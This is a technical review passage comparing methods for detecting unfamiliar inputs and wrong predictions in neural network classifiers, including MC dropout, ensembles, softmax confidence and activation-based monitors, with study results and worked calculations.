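Suppose two units contribute about 3 and 4 on nearly all familiar inputs with above-average predictions. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance is 9 + 16 = 25. The table shows what happens for four other inputs, assuming their predictions are also above average.

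| Contributions | Dropout variance | Dropout | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 12 | 225 | Flags the input | Flags the input |
| 4 and 3 | 25 | Accepts it | Flags it |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | Accepts it | Flags it |
| 3 and 4 | 25 | Accepts it | Accepts it |

These differences come from the mechanism, so tuning or extra passes would not remove them. This form of dropout misses unfamiliar inputs whose contributions are small, or ordinary in size but combined in an unusual way. The last row shows feature collapse, which causes both methods to fail. With dropout in earlier layers, the spread depends on more than these contributions, so the contrast is weaker.

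Ray's noise images may be an example of the mechanism. Softmax confidence and nearest neighbours used the same network, so the higher AUROC for nearest neighbours (0.9911, against 0.9135 for softmax confidence) must come from comparing activations with the training record. MC dropout scored only 0.9053, even though its network was more accurate. This would make sense if the noise produced unusual activations that were not unusually large, but Ray did not measure their size.

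Franke and colleagues found a low correlation between coverage and ordinary errors, which also fits the mechanism. A familiar input may be hard to predict because the data are noisy, but still produce activations that were common in training, so there is no reason to expect low coverage.

The set-up could explain most of the other differences. The fairest comparisons give both methods the same network, trained with dropout, as Berger and colleagues, Sjögren and Trygg, and Mulder and colleagues roughly did. Their results still varied. Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, dropout did better on fractures and brain signals, and DIME and dropout tied over a mixed set of tasks. Distance monitors did very well when the activations of unfamiliar inputs formed a separate group, but lost their advantage when those activations overlapped with those of familiar inputs.

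### Computation, memory and access

The methods also differ in what they need before and during use, as the table shows for these studies. "Unfamiliar examples" means OOD data used to choose a method's settings.

| Method | Runs per input | Stored from the training data | Dropout layers | Access to activations | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 10 to 50 | Nothing | Required | Not required | Not used |
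| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10, one per network | Nothing, but several sets of weights | Not required | Not required | Not used |
| Nearest neighbours | 1, plus a search | One list of activations per training input | Not required | Required | Used by Mulder and colleagues to choose the number of neighbours |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | Class averages and a covariance matrix | Not required | Required | Not required |
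| Activation coverage | 1, plus a backward pass | Counts for each unit | Not required | Required | Used by Franke and colleagues to choose settings |

One full pass of Ray's ResNet-18 on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 0.56 billion multiplications, so 20 passes take about 11.1 billion. A nearest-neighbour monitor needs one pass, after which it compares the 512 activations of the last hidden layer with those of every training image. With 50,000 training images, the comparison takes 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million multiplications, less than 5% of a pass. The monitor's total is about 0.58 billion, or about one nineteenth of the computation for 20 passes.

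In exchange, the monitor needs more memory. At 4 bytes per number, 50,000 lists of 512 activations take up 102.4 megabytes, more than twice the roughly 45 megabytes needed for the network's own 11.2 million weights. The averages and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis monitor need only 1.1 megabytes for ten classes, and coverage with 50 bins per unit needs about 0.1 megabytes. MC dropout needs no extra storage except for the outputs of its passes. An ensemble of five such networks takes up about 223 megabytes.

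When dropout comes only before the output, as in Ray's experiment, MC dropout instead takes less computation than the nearest-neighbour search, because the program repeats only the last step. With 512 activations and ten classes, this step takes 5,120 multiplications, so 20 repeats take 102,400. The nearest-neighbour search takes 250 times that number. Franke and colleagues claim that coverage requires less computation than MC dropout. This holds for their own networks, which had dropout throughout, but not for every placement of dropout.

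Running time can also grow much less than the amount of computation. Raina and Schmah report that Bayesian scores from 500 sampled networks took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds, while ordinary scores took 0.002 to 0.03 seconds, a slowdown of far less than a factor of 500.

As Franke and colleagues point out, many modern convolutional networks have no dropout layers, and for these networks MC dropout usually requires retraining. Dropout can also reduce accuracy, as Sjögren and Trygg observed when they added it to their part-of-speech network at a rate of 20%. An activation monitor works with an existing network, but someone must first run the training data, or similar familiar data, through that network. If that data is no longer available, MC dropout can still run on a network that already contains dropout.

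Neither method works through a service that returns only the final answer. MC dropout doesn't require reading the activations, but the user must be able to turn on dropout inside the network. Both methods also need a set of familiar inputs for choosing the alarm threshold, for example the score that 95% of those inputs stay below.

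## Whether the signals predict wrong answers

Most of the comparisons so far scored a detector by whether it recognised unfamiliar inputs. Many users instead want to know whether the network's answer is wrong. Flagging wrong answers is called error detection or failure prediction, and it overlaps only partly with OOD detection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes four separate research fields on such failures, each with its own measures and baselines.

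### Four combinations of input and answer

A network that labels photographs of animals can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It may label a clear photograph of a dog correctly (familiar and right) or call it a wolf (familiar and wrong). It may recognise a dog in thick fog although its training photographs had no fog (unfamiliar and right), or call a car a horse (unfamiliar and wrong). Suppose 1,000 inputs divide up as follows.

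| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Unfamiliar input | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects only the 50 unfamiliar inputs. This removes 30 of the 110 wrong answers (27%) but also 20 right ones, and raises accuracy on the accepted inputs to 91.6%, from 89.0% without a detector. A perfect error detector would reject all 110 wrong answers and keep all 890 right ones.

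### The argument for counting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor's job is to reject wrong predictions before they do harm, and that researchers should score it on that. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call detecting all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. The scope depends on the particular network, so retraining can change it, whereas whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data.

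They also object that OOD has no clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images to a moderate level, a network's accuracy dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. It is a matter of opinion whether those images are OOD, but anyone with labels can check the network's answers. They see OOD detection as an unnecessary stand-in for error detection, since errors are easy to measure directly.

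To test how good a stand-in it is, they used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as familiar data. They paired each with nine unfamiliar datasets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network fail. Testing two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, on every pairing gave 54 scenarios.

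The first test simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by giving it the true origin of each image. On images from new classes, the median share of errors it caught was below 0.93. On altered and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

The figure for new classes depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. If 500 of 1,000 inputs show new classes and the network misclassifies 8% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches 500 of 540 errors, or 93%. If only 50 inputs show new classes and the error rate on the rest is still 8%, it catches 50 of 126, or 40%. If a network rarely receives inputs from new classes, the detector would therefore miss a much larger share of the network's errors than this benchmark suggests.

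Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, softmax confidence, energy (the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the classes), and versions of the last two with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. The ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar inputs. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way for unfamiliar inputs. ReAct's benefit was also easier to see when they counted errors.

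The box monitor may have led partly because its setting was stricter. It gives a yes-or-no answer with no threshold to adjust, while the other five used the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. The study shows that the choice of goal matters, but none of the six methods was MC dropout, so it doesn't show where dropout would rank.

A monitor built to catch errors shouldn't treat misclassified training images as examples of safe behaviour. The ResNet misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but their activations were often far from the rest of their class and enlarged the boxes. Across all 54 scenarios, leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68.

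### Right answers by luck

When an input belongs to an unknown class, any answer the network gives is wrong, so a monitor that correctly flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) also correctly flags an error. Guérin and colleagues accept this. The disagreement is about familiar objects in new conditions, where a right answer may be luck. If heavy blur reduces a ten-class network to 10% accuracy, the network does no better than guessing, and its few right answers are no reason to trust it. Yet if monitors are scored by whether they catch errors, rejecting one of those right answers still counts as a false alarm.

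Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count every accepted out-of-distribution (OOD) input as a failure, even if the network classifies it correctly. Their OOD images show classes the network wasn't trained on, so every answer is wrong and counting only wrong answers would give the same scores. The scores could differ for familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog, which the network might still classify correctly, but their tests don't include such images.

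Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also be useful for reasons other than predicting wrong answers. For example, an operator may want to know that a camera is failing even while the network still gets most images right.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty-based methods wrongly equate high uncertainty with unfamiliarity, and that feature-based methods do the same with distance between activations. High uncertainty on a familiar image can still be useful for detecting errors. An alarm on an ambiguous digit, for example, is a false OOD alarm but a sensible warning that the answer may be wrong.

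### Softmax scores, dropout and ensembles

*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared how well uncertainty scores detect errors. In its set-up, a supervisor accepts a prediction if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise starts a fallback, such as stopping a car or asking a person. Weiss and Tonella set the threshold using familiar validation images so that the supervisor would reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions.

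The study used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. Softmax confidence and MC dropout were computed on the same trained networks, so any difference between them comes from the repeated passes. The ensembles had up to 50 networks. The test data included ordinary images and corrupted images of the known classes, described in the paper as out-of-distribution, but no images of new classes.

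The table gives results on the corrupted images at the 10% setting. The score is the top softmax probability, averaged over passes for MC dropout and over networks for the ensemble. The ImageNet figures are averages over eight pretrained networks and include no ensemble.

| Images | Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, accepted images | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
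| Digits | MC dropout | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Digits | Deep ensemble | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Traffic signs | Softmax confidence | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Traffic signs | MC dropout | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Traffic signs | Deep ensemble | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
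| ImageNet | Softmax confidence | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | MC dropout | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Every method raised accuracy by rejecting doubtful predictions, and MC dropout did almost exactly as well as softmax confidence. On the traffic signs, MC dropout was slightly more accurate but accepted fewer images. In the earlier tests by Galil and colleagues, MC dropout did worse than softmax confidence at this task.

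Weiss and Tonella combined accuracy and acceptance into one number by taking the harmonic mean of the two. Softmax confidence on the corrupted digits got 2 × 0.96 × 0.49 / (0.96 + 0.49) = 0.65. They then ranked 15 combinations of method and score on the digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Ensembles that used the variation ratio, the share of networks that disagree with the overall choice, had the best average rank, 2.83. Average ranks were between 6.1 and 7.6 for the other ensemble scores, 6.2 and 6.7 for softmax scores, and 6.1 and 7.3 for MC dropout scores.

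The variation ratio probably leads partly because it accepts more inputs. It can take only a limited number of values, so its threshold can't always match the target. On the corrupted digits, it accepted 65% of the images with an accuracy of 0.91 and scored 0.76. The same type of ensemble with average softmax accepted 46% with an accuracy of 0.96 and scored 0.63. Average softmax may still be better for a safety-critical system, because a smaller share of its accepted answers was wrong.

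Mutual information also performed inconsistently, with the best average rank of the four dropout scores on the three smaller tasks and the worst on ImageNet. Because it ignores aleatoric uncertainty, it might miss errors on ambiguous images, but these ranks don't show whether it does.

Weiss and Tonella recommend always using a supervisor, preferably a deep ensemble if there is enough computing power. Otherwise, they suggest either MC dropout, which trains quickly but predicts slowly, or softmax scores, which are fast at both but have less theory behind them. About 20 dropout passes or ensemble networks are enough for most scores, though the variation ratio may need more. Dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well, and raising the rate just to get more randomness can make the detector worse. No method was best on every task, so they also advise checking the supervisor once it is in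 use.

### Interval and Gaussian monitors

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) tested activation monitors on the same goal. It starts with a Gaussian monitor, which fits a bell curve to each unit's values for each class and records the interval that contains about 95% of them. Stray training images affect this interval less than they affect a box.

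Even a familiar image will usually produce some values outside these intervals. The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 64 units, so about three values would lie outside on average. If the units were independent, only 4% of familiar images would have all 64 values inside. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when too few values are within their intervals.

Like the box monitor, the new version clusters each class's correctly classified training images. It then fits separate intervals to each cluster. Hashemi and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 90% of correctly classified familiar images, then measured the share of errors each monitor caught. They left out unfamiliar images that the network still classified correctly. The table shows these percentages for familiar images and for one set of new images per network.

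| Monitor | CIFAR-10 errors | CIFAR-100 images | German traffic sign errors | Chinese traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no clusters | 5.20 | 3.00 | 21.65 | 36.44 |
| Gaussian, no clusters, earlier layer | 10.82 | 8.00 | 41.13 | 49.14 |
| Gaussian, three clusters | 21.71 | 20.00 | 49.93 | 62.83 |
| Mahalanobis, no clusters | 24.21 | 25.00 | – | – |

Clustering made the Gaussian monitor much better, but the best monitors still missed about half of the errors on familiar traffic signs and three quarters of those on CIFAR-10. An alarm on a random 10% of images would catch 10% of the errors, so the best CIFAR-10 monitors were only a little more than twice as good as chance. Without clusters, the Gaussian monitor in the last hidden layer caught less than 10% of the errors. Its alarm depends on a whole number of units, so its real false alarm rate may have been below 10%.

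Every monitor except the earlier-layer one read each unit's sum before ReLU. Reading the sums before ReLU mattered more than clustering. The best clustered monitor on the last hidden layer caught only 1.58% of the errors on familiar CIFAR-10 images when it read values after ReLU. ReLU sets every negative sum to zero, which removes differences the monitor could have used.

Hashemi and colleagues did not test softmax confidence, but figures from Weiss and Tonella allow a rough comparison. Their softmax supervisor accepted 83% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on those images was 0.89, compared with 0.82 on all images. The supervisor caught about half of the errors, roughly twice the share that the activation monitors caught, while rejecting about 10% of the right answers. The two studies used different networks, and errors may have been easier to find in one than in the other. Activation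 monitors can do much better on simple data. The on/off monitor of Cheng and colleagues caught 69% of the errors on handwritten digits.

### Both goals on the same networks

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) avoids the problem of different networks. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but each with a different training method. The OOD images came from eight sources, ranging from photographs similar to the training images to digits and artificial test images.

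The table lists three AUROCs, in percent, for each detector. One measures how well the detector separates familiar images the network answered correctly from those it answered wrongly. The other two measure how well it separates each of these groups from OOD images. GRAM, the third detector in the table, monitors activation statistics in layers from early to late.

| Detector | Right against wrong, familiar images | Right familiar against OOD | Wrong familiar against OOD |
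|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

Softmax confidence was by far the best of the three at detecting errors. It also separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar ones slightly better than the other two. But it confused OOD images with familiar images the network had misclassified, since both tend to get low confidence. GRAM detected errors no better than chance, but it separated OOD images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified familiar images. It was the second-best of the 21 OOD detectors by average rank over the 56 networks.

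The ordinary OOD AUROC is an average of the last two columns, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers. For a network that is right on 77% of familiar images, softmax confidence would score 0.77 × 90.72 + 0.23 × 67.70 = 85.4. Nearest neighbours would score 87.9 and GRAM 89.7. The activation monitors therefore score higher on OOD detection because they raise fewer false alarms on familiar images that the network misclassifies, which an error detector should flag.

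*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found a similar division on four smaller image datasets. Simple scores based on class probabilities detected errors best in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the OOD images became less like the training data.

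### Matching the signal to the goal

Softmax confidence is the better choice for detecting mistakes on familiar images, and an activation monitor is often better for detecting unfamiliar images. The evidence for softmax confidence is fairly strong because it comes from many networks and more than one type of architecture. Whether an activation monitor is better for unfamiliar images depends more on the data and the network. Krumpl and colleagues found that the combination of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in OOD AUROC, more than either did alone.

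As an error detector, MC dropout has shown no consistent advantage over softmax confidence that would justify the extra forward passes, whereas an ensemble often also makes the network more accurate. The two 2026 studies of image classifiers did not test MC dropout, and neither did Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. In regression tests, Franke and colleagues did compare it with an activation monitor, both for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for predicting errors. On most datasets, the monitor's coverage measure followed errors less closely than dropout did.

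To detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, Li and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds, and accept an input only if its softmax confidence and a separate OOD score both pass. They measure risk as the share of accepted inputs that are misclassified or OOD, averaged over all levels of acceptance. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with far-OOD images, the risk was 0.368 with softmax confidence alone, 0.549 with the OOD score GRAM alone and 0.313 with both. On near-OOD images, adding GRAM to softmax confidence lowered the risk only from 0.203 to 0.201.

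These figures come from the best pair of thresholds at every level, which a designer can't know in advance. Li and colleagues also chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and tested them on handwritten digits, with ReAct as the second score. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and gets right. F1 was 24.4 out of 100 with softmax confidence alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both, so the second threshold still helped slightly.

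## Methods that combine dropout with activations

MC dropout normally compares only the outputs of its passes, and an activation monitor normally reads the activations of a single run. Several methods combine the two by keeping dropout on, recording the activations in every pass, and measuring how much the activations vary for the same input.

The activations can vary even when the class probabilities do not. Suppose a two-class network produces logits of (1, 0) on one dropout pass and (6, 5) on another. Softmax returns 0.73 and 0.27 both times, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. Predictive entropy, mutual information and every other score computed from the probabilities therefore cannot distinguish the two passes. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this property of softmax to argue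 that the activations contain information the usual dropout scores lose. Whether that information helps to recognise unfamiliar inputs has to be tested by experiment.

### An early combination for adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network fail. A person may not notice the changes. Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked for such images by combining two signals: the variance between dropout passes and the density of training activations around the new image's activations.

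Each signal can detect attacks that the other misses. If the attack pushes the activations into a region that training images rarely reached, the density is low even when all the dropout passes agree. If the activations fall among those of a familiar class but close to the border with another, the density may look normal while the passes disagree.

Later work found such detectors unreliable against attackers who know about them. These attackers can search for a change to the input that fools the classifier while keeping both scores in their usual range. More recent methods that combine the two have mostly dealt with inputs not designed to defeat the detector.

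### Measuring the spread at each layer

Nguyen and colleagues add dropout before every layer of the network and use the following procedure:

1. Run the input T times with dropout on. They used 32 passes and a dropout rate of 0.1.
2. At each layer, store the T lists of activations, which they call randomised embeddings.
3. Calculate the cosine distance between every two lists from the same layer. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. With 32 passes there are 496 pairs.
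4. Keep the largest distance at each layer as that layer's spread.
5. Give the spreads of all layers to a small classifier, along with predictive entropy, mutual information and the maximum mean probability. The classifier learns from labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The largest distance can only rise as passes are added, so spreads are comparable only between inputs that had the same number of passes.

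This method compares an input's activations with one another, whereas an activation monitor compares them with a record from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues see this as an advantage where storage limits or regulations rule out keeping such a record. However, the method needs some unfamiliar examples to train the small classifier, and many activation monitors don't need any.

### Why Euclidean distance gave the wrong order

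Euclidean distance is the obvious measure of spread, and an earlier system for judging the quality of face photographs used it. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a LeNet-5 digit classifier, with notMNIST, a set of printed letters, as the unfamiliar data. After 10 rounds of training, when accuracy had levelled off at 98.85%, the last layer's activations were less spread out for letters than for digits, so a detector that flagged large spreads would have accepted the letters and rejected the digits.

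After 100 rounds of training, letters were mostly more spread out than digits, but the two groups still overlapped considerably and accuracy on digits was no better. A designer would have no obvious way of knowing when to stop training. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights during training to limit how far a layer can stretch distances, produced a consistent but wrong order, with letters again less spread out than digits.

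The cause was the length of the activation lists. The squared Euclidean distance between two lists u and v is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Short lists are close together whatever the angle. Letters produced shorter lists than digits, the same weak activation that can reduce the logit variance under dropout. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted Euclidean spread against average length, digits and letters followed nearly the same line. The spread therefore contained little beyond the length, which a single run without dropout can supply.

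Three pairs of lists show how cosine distance removes the effect.

| Two passes | Length of each list | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 5 | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The first two pairs have the same angle and differ only in length. Euclidean distance makes the second pair look ten times as stable, while cosine distance gives both the same value. The passes in the third pair point in quite different directions. Their cosine distance is ten times that of the first pair, but their Euclidean distance is less than a third as large.

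With cosine distance, the letters were more spread out than the digits after only 10 rounds of training, and the groups overlapped less. One possible reason is that when an input activates few units, dropping one of them changes the direction of its list of activations more, so the direction varies more from pass to pass. For example, suppose a layer passes on four incoming activations unchanged, apart from dropout. If all four are 1 and dropout removes one, the cosine distance between the full and the thinned list is 0.13. If two are 1 and two are 0, removing one of the active ones gives a distance of 0.29.

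Nguyen and colleagues note that rescaling every list to length 1, as Müller and Hein do for the Mahalanobis monitor, would work here too.

### Results on images, text and malware

Nguyen and colleagues tested the spreads on three kinds of data:

- **Images.** The network learned MNIST digits. The unfamiliar sets were clothing, Japanese characters and printed letters. The small classifier trained on one of these sets and had to detect the other two.
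- **Text.** A network that reads single characters learned to tell apart French, Spanish, German, English, Italian and Portuguese. The unfamiliar languages were Basque, Polish, Luganda, Finnish, Tongan and Xhosa. Again, the classifier trained on one and had to detect the rest.
- **Malware.** MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a program, learned to recognise malicious files. One unfamiliar set held 363 files from malware families absent from the training data. The other came from a Brazilian financial institution.

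The small classifier was either a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the scores, or a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The table compares AUROCs with the three output scores alone and with the spreads added. The values for images and text are averages over all choices of training and test set.

| Task | Labelled examples per group | Logistic regression, outputs only | Logistic regression, with spreads | Random forest, outputs only | Random forest, with spreads |
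|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| Images | 10 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| Text | 100 | 0.886 | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.927 |
| Text | 10 | 0.867 | 0.919 | 0.834 | 0.914 |
| New malware families | 100 | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.757 | 0.791 |
| New malware families | 25 | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Brazilian malware | 100 | 0.685 | 0.741 | 0.724 | 0.839 |
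| Brazilian malware | 25 | 0.668 | 0.712 | 0.679 | 0.776 |

Adding the spreads improved the results in nearly every row, but some gains look larger than they are because they are measured from the weaker classifier. Without the spreads, a user would choose whichever classifier works better on the output scores, which was usually logistic regression. Compared with that baseline, the gain on images was 0.016 with 1,000 examples and 0.010 with ten, and the gain on text was 0.041 with 100 examples and 0.052 with ten. The largest improvement on text, from 0.765 to 0.915 with Tongan as the training language, was for a random forest, but logistic regression had already reached 0.857 without the spreads.

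The spreads added almost nothing on new malware families, which come closest to what a security team needs to find. The best AUROC rose by 0.004 with 100 labelled examples and fell by 0.008 with 25. MalConv had dropout only before its last, fully connected layers, so the method could not measure any effect of dropout on the earlier layers.

The Brazilian files gave the largest gain, 0.115 with 100 examples, but this test was easier because the classifier was trained and tested on files from the same source. It could therefore learn the peculiarities of that source. In the image and text tests, it had to generalize to a kind of input absent from its training data.

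The choice of distance also mattered in the final detectors. In a repeat of the image experiment, Euclidean spreads raised the random forest's AUROC by only about 0.004 with 1,000 examples per group. With ten examples per group, they lowered the average AUROC of logistic regression from 0.966 to 0.946.

The text experiment also included Catalan, which is only slightly unfamiliar because it is closely related to French, Italian and Spanish. Basque has no known relatives. The cosine spreads placed Catalan between the familiar languages and Basque, but the distributions of mutual information for Catalan and Basque were almost indistinguishable.

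### The need for labelled unfamiliar examples

To avoid needing even ten labelled examples per group, Nguyen and colleagues fitted two standard outlier detectors to familiar digits only. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats an input as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Its average AUROC over the three unfamiliar sets was 0.860 with the output scores alone and 0.870 with the spreads added. The second detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the familiar data. Adding the spreads lowered its AUROC from about 0.54 to 0.24, far below chance.

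Ten labelled examples per group gave logistic regression an average AUROC of 0.970, so in this experiment the labels helped about ten times as much as the spreads. Even the isolation forest's thresholds worked less well once the spreads were added, and its accuracy fell from 77–80% to 62–65%. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which layers' spreads rise on unfamiliar inputs and by how much, but a detector fitted only to familiar data lacks this information.

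### Entropy inside a segmentation network

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. MC dropout gives an uncertainty for each pixel, but the uncertain pixels often don't match the unfamiliar object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty* (Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier, 2023) therefore measures the uncertainty of a single short list of numbers, computed inside the network, that describes the whole image.

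Their network, a Probabilistic U-Net, handles ambiguous images by producing several possible segmentations. One part of it, the prior net, turns the image into a mean and a variance for each number in a list called the latent vector. Each vector drawn from these distributions leads to a different segmentation. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the image through the prior net 32 times with DropBlock on in its last feature map. DropBlock removes whole patches, since neighbouring activations in a convolutional layer hold much the same information and removing single ones has little effect.
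2. In each pass, draw one latent vector from the predicted means and variances.
3. Estimate the entropy of the 32 vectors, either for the vector as a whole or separately for each number in it.
4. Compare the result with the entropies of labelled normal and anomalous images, and calculate the probability that the new image is anomalous.

The entropy here is computed for a continuous quantity and increases with its spread. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which gives 1.42 for σ = 1 and 0.73 for σ = 0.5.

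In step 4, the program places a small bump at each recorded entropy and adds up the bumps separately for normal and anomalous images, which gives a density curve for each group. If a new image's entropy has a density of 0.3 on the normal curve and 0.9 on the anomalous curve, and both groups are equally common, the probability that it is anomalous is 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.75.

This step matters because some anomalous images had very high entropy while others had very low entropy, meaning that the passes agreed closely even though the image was unfamiliar. Flagging only high entropy would miss the second group, but using two density curves can catch both.

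The test used Woodscape, a collection of fisheye images from cars, with pictures taken through dirty lenses as the anomalies. Many of these pictures came from short sequences of nearly identical frames, so Arnez and colleagues kept only one or two from each sequence. That left 280 images for fitting the density curves and 120 for testing, with anomalies making up half of each set. FPR90 in the table is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 90%.

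| Quantity given to the classifier | F1 | AUROC | FPR90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the latent vector | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the whole vector | 0.797 | 0.855 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of each number in the vector | 0.849 | 0.946 | 0.16 |

The best version has a large lead over Mahalanobis distance, but it gives the classifier several numbers per image, while the distance provides only one. The entropy of the whole vector is also a single number, and its lead of 0.086 is modest for a test with 60 images in each group. A classifier given the latent vector itself, from one run without dropout, would have been a fairer comparison for the best version.

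Two other features of the set-up make the result hard to interpret. First, the normal images came from Woodscape's training set, which the segmentation network had probably learned from. Part of the difference in entropy may therefore reflect whether the network had seen the images before, rather than whether the lens was dirty. Second, the latent vectors vary both because the dropout mask changes their means and because the program then samples at random around those means. If the predicted variance is 0.25 in every pass and the variance of the means between passes is 0.04, the total is 0.29, and dropout contributes only about a seventh of it. A single run without dropout would also give a predicted variance, but the study doesn't report how well that would have worked alone. It also gives no figures for the uncertainty of the output.

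Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection*, extended the approach to standard image classifiers and object detectors. They report performance comparable to the best existing methods, with less computation than other Bayesian approaches. They acknowledge that researchers had largely neglected sampling methods because these methods took more computation and performed worse than scores from one ordinary run.

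### Adapting the dropout rate to each input

Rate-In is based on the idea that a network can lose more activations on a familiar input than on an unfamiliar one before its computation degrades. For each input, it therefore searches for the highest dropout rate that each layer can withstand. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Rate-In as a baseline for GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein.

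For each of the six places in GEMS with dropout, the program compares the activations that enter with those that leave. If ρ is the correlation between them, it estimates the information that gets through as

I ≈ −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.90 without dropout and 0.88 with it. The information then falls from 0.83 to 0.74, which is about the 10% loss Graber and colleagues aimed for. The search starts at a dropout rate of 0.3. The program multiplies the rate by 0.9 if the loss is too high and by 1.1 if it is too low. It stops when the loss is within two percentage points of the target or after 20 attempts, each of which averages five passes.

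The program then makes 30 predictions with dropout on everywhere, at the rates it has found, and calculates

score = variance of the predictions + 0.3 × variance of the rates across layers + 0.2 × (average number of attempts / 20)

This score omits the tolerated rate, although the purpose of the search was to find it. An input that tolerates a rate of only 0.1 in every layer has no variance across layers but needs many attempts, because lowering the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 takes about ten reductions. Ten increases raise the rate from 0.3 to 0.78, so an exceptionally robust input gets the same penalty as a fragile one. A score based on the average tolerated rate would follow the original idea more closely.

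Graber and colleagues removed seven protein families from the training data and used them as unfamiliar inputs. An eighth set, CASF2016, was only moderately unfamiliar. They compared Rate-In with monitors of GEMS's activations, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, and reported the best of five monitors for each set. Their own method measures the path from each molecular structure to noise, using a separately trained diffusion model that learns to turn noise back into structures. The table gives the AUROCs.

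| Unfamiliar set | Rate-In | Best activation monitor | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASF2016 | 0.444 | 0.554 | 0.708 |
| Serine/threonine kinases | 0.581 | 0.804 | 0.842 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.664 | 0.928 | 0.888 |
| Estrogen receptors | 0.541 | 0.721 | 0.754 |
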